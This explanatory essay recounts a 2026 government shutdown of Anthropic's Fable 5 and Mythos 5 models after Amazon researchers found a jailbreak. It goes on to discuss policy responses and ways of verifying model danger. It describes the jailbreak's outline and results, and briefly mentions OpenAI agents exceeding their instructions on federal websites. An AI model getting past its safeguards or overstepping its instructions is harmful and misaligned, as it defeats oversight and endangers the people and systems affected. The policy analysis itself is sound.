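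Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Officials had told the company that this would be the order's first test case.

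On 10 June Amodei published an essay calling for compulsory testing of advanced models by qualified third parties. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that he used Mythos as the "emblematic example" of the threat such models pose to national security.

The next day Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, called Bessent. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable 5. Accounts of the following day conflict. Sacks said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix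 anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

That afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei called to say the order meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

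Anthropic objected the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter contained no specific details of the danger, and that the jailbreak it had seen amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that recalling every developer's products over such findings would stop all new releases by the leading developers. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

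More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter two days later. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask for the technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

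Anthropic meanwhile sent engineers to Washington. An official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

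*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers concluded that Washington had a "kill switch" for technology their countries relied on.

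### How serious the jailbreak was

Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describes a much more limited result. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

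Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them, and the experts also said in their open letter that other leading models had the same weakness. The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak had produced, but it doesn't settle what more work might have produced. Fable 5 is a stronger model than GPT-5.5, so the same weakness in its safeguards could matter more.

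The new safeguards block the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but they also stop more harmless requests from programmers. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That seems to conflict with the official's account that CAISI demanded further fixes, though safeguards can be very good in general and still have one weakness that a tester wants fixed.

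### Did officials rely on Anthropic's own warnings?

In April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and some people thought the June shutdown was the natural result. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought that a company calling its product "a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it eventually. Girnus was guessing at officials' reasoning, and the officials themselves gave other reasons.

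| Possible reason | Who offered it | Evidence and objections |
|---|---|---|
| A way past Fable 5's safeguards | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic confirmed the jailbreak but thought it minor |
| Use by foreign military intelligence | Lutnick's letter | The department published no evidence |
| Suspected access by a China-linked group | A source quoted by Semafor | Anthropic said officials did not raise this when discussing the jailbreak |
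| Anthropic's response to the jailbreak | Sacks and other officials | People close to Anthropic denied that it refused to act |
| Anthropic's earlier warnings | Girnus, and Sacks in part | No known passage of the letter cites them |

The law Lutnick used may largely explain the reason given in his letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the two powers he cited covers exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. To use that power, he had to describe that danger, whatever had prompted the letter. The firm also notes that the department had previously advised companies that using software remotely isn't an export. If Lutnick's aim was to take the models offline, as his reply to Amodei suggests, the rule about foreigners was a means of doing so.

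The suspicion about China had come up before. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without needing to be threatened. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, could not establish which group had supposedly gained access to the model, or how.

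Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, gave the fullest official answer at a House hearing in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own view of the risk of letting the model spread. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the technical assessment to CAISI. If he was right, the government did more than take Anthropic's or Amazon's word. But the department hasn't published the assessment, and an official told Axios only that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention. Those tests may have come before or after the letter.

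Sacks provides the best evidence that the warnings played a part. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that he accused the company of having lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He argued that if the model was a weapon, a way to unlock it could hardly be minor. He was using Anthropic's own description of the danger to answer its claim that there was little danger. Eight months earlier, in the post quoted by Pietsch, he had called the company's warnings fear-mongering. He may have changed his mind about this model, or he may have been using Anthropic's claims against it while still not believing them. But Lutnick signed the letter, and an adviser's public defence of the decision doesn't show how the government made it.

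A warning could also have influenced the decision without anyone citing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jailbreak has a 10% chance of exposing everything a model can do, and that this would cause $50 billion of damage if the model is as dangerous as its developer has said. An official who thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer's description is accurate expects a loss of $0.5 billion, while one who thinks there is an 80% chance expects a loss of $4 billion. If a shutdown costs $1 billion, only the second official will order it. That official's confidence might come from the developer's announcement, the British tests or classified work, and the letter would read the same whichever it was.

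OpenAI's experience suggests that Anthropic's statements were not the whole cause. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Altman said the process wasn't quite "optimal". By then officials were worried about advanced models from more than one company. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

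There is therefore no proof that officials relied on Anthropic's warnings when they ordered the shutdown. The warnings probably made officials more willing to believe that a jailbreak was serious, and certainly made it harder for Anthropic to persuade them that it wasn't.

### From "hoax" to accord

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay on pacing AI, Trump published posts that the Associated Press reported as a dismissal of AI's risks. Vance made his remark about a Trojan horse the same day. Eleven weeks earlier, Trump's Commerce Department had been enforcing a worldwide restriction on two AI models because of their risks.

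The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the bank meeting and the June controls concerned hacking, while the posts concerned the destruction of humanity. Someone can believe that a model can break into a bank and still think extinction is a fantasy. Officials can also test a model's hacking skill now, but nobody can test a forecast of extinction. A government that accepts the warnings it can check and dismisses the rest behaves much like the listener in Farrell and Rabin's account of cheap talk.

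This explanation fits later events less well. On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for all AI, so the accord's name doesn't by itself show a change of heart about the most extreme risks. Early in October Trump also created a task force under the director of national intelligence.

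Events in late September may have mattered more than any company's warning. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing. Midterm elections were five weeks away, and most voters were worried about AI. The timing doesn't show which of these influenced Trump, or whether officials had planned the accord before any of them.

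In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" to manage carefully, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. By then he was treating the danger as real enough to justify voluntary promises but not strict laws. Competition with China gives him a reason for that position whatever he thinks of the warnings, just as competition gives a developer a reason to keep building.

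### The Chinese Communist Party's journal

In the same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay that took the extreme risks more seriously than Trump had. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

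The essay doesn't show that Chinese leaders believe American developers, since it could have been based on the summer's incidents or on Chinese research. Chinese readers of the companies' warnings are also divided. The Fudan University researchers interpreted Anthropic's June report as part of a commercial and political campaign.

China has a reason to talk about danger, because its developers are some months behind the American ones and have less computing power, and it would gain if Washington slowed American companies down. An essay that only foreigners read would therefore be suspect. But party officials also read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership thinks, and some of them may then become stricter with Chinese developers. Farrell and Gibbons's idea of mutual discipline applies here, because a public exaggeration meant for Washington could hold back China's own industry.

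Actions would be better evidence of what Chinese regulators believe. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life. Such rules could address ordinary concerns, such as fraud or political content, without touching the dangers in the essay. A decision by regulators to delay a leading domestic model because of a risk of losing control of it would show much more.

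### Experiments with policymakers

All of this is inferred from events that had many causes. Researchers have also run experiments on politicians and officials, but no experiment seems to have given policymakers the same AI warning and varied whether it came from a company or an independent expert, which is the comparison that matters most here.

The closest evidence on how legislators respond to such warnings is a field experiment published in 2023 by the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. With The Future Society, a think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy. Some messages offered expert information and others told a story. They recorded whether legislators followed the links or signed up for a webinar, and found that stories attracted about as much engagement as expert information. This suggests that a vivid account of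 an AI agent attacking a company could win attention as effectively as a technical report, and developers can easily supply such accounts. But the experiment didn't measure how legislators voted, and the emails came from a non-profit rather than a company with something to sell.

Politicians who pay attention to evidence may also misread it. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish local politicians figures on how satisfied people were with different providers of a service, and asked which provider did better. The politicians were more likely to misread the figures when the answer went against their views on public and private services. Giving them more evidence increased this bias, although the researchers had expected the opposite. If AI warnings work the same way, a 244-page system card may reinforce a legislator's existing scepticism or worry. The effect could be weaker,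 though, if attitudes to AI are less fixed than attitudes to privatisation.

Officials can respond well to evidence when it comes with something practical to do. In experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. The policy was cheap, proven and useful to the mayor, while slowing AI development is none of these. The letters policy does resemble the advice that Bessent and Powell gave the banks.

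Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments in which policymakers, development workers and researchers revised their estimates of how well aid programmes worked. The participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. Officials with the same habits would be slow to accept a warning and, once they had accepted it, too confident in its details. But the participants probably hoped the programmes would succeed, and an official with no stake in AI might be less biased towards good news.

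### Checking without taking a company's word

A government doesn't need to know whether a developer is sincere if it can find out for itself whether a model is dangerous. It has four main ways to do this, and it learns something different from each.

| Method | What it can verify | What it can miss | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | What one version of a model can do and how well its safeguards hold | Abilities the tests don't bring out | CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute in Britain |
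| Access before release | The same, while the developer can still change or withhold the model | Later versions, and developers that decline to take part | The voluntary American scheme of 2 June |
| Incident reporting | That a particular failure or attack happened | Incidents the company didn't notice or report | California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act and Anthropic's June agreement |
| Outside audit | Whether a company followed its own rules and described its results accurately | Dangers that nobody at the company looked for | Promised by six companies under the White House Accord |

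Fable 5 shows the limits of testing before release. Anthropic says that the American and British governments, private testers and its own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. Amazon's researchers still found a way past them within days of the launch. Once a model is on sale, far more people try to break it than any agency can employ. Testing can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but not that safeguards will always prevent it.

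Testers also need to agree on how bad a finding is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks after the June episode. Anthropic's proposal scores each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first two. With a scale, Lutnick and Amodei could have argued about specific scores instead of whether the jailbreak was "serious". However, the companies writing this scale have an interest in low scores.

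The American scheme is voluntary in a limited sense. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they don't follow the scheme. This gives the government access without a new law, but developers have to guess what will trigger a restriction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) objects that private orders to single companies leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Such orders also prevent anyone else from learning whether the original warning was right.

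Incident reports are harder to dismiss as advertising, because they describe events that already happened and often embarrass the company. SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which can also demand access to a model and test it.

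The company usually knows about an incident first. If a report leads to a shutdown, the next company will be slower to look for problems, and its partners may hesitate to pass on what they find. The export controls followed a report by one of Anthropic's own investors. A regulator can reduce this reluctance by punishing concealment more heavily than the incident, but it then needs an independent way to discover what a company concealed.

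Audits could provide one. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what to check. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient with a company that chooses and pays them. The Stanford report on foundation models warned of a similar problem with testers who depend on a developer for access.

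CAISI and the AI Security Institute cannot tell by testing a model why its developer issued a warning, but an auditor with access to the developer's internal records could see who proposed the warning and when. For Mythos Preview, the auditor could check whether Anthropic's safety staff had recommended withholding the model before anyone started drafting the announcement.
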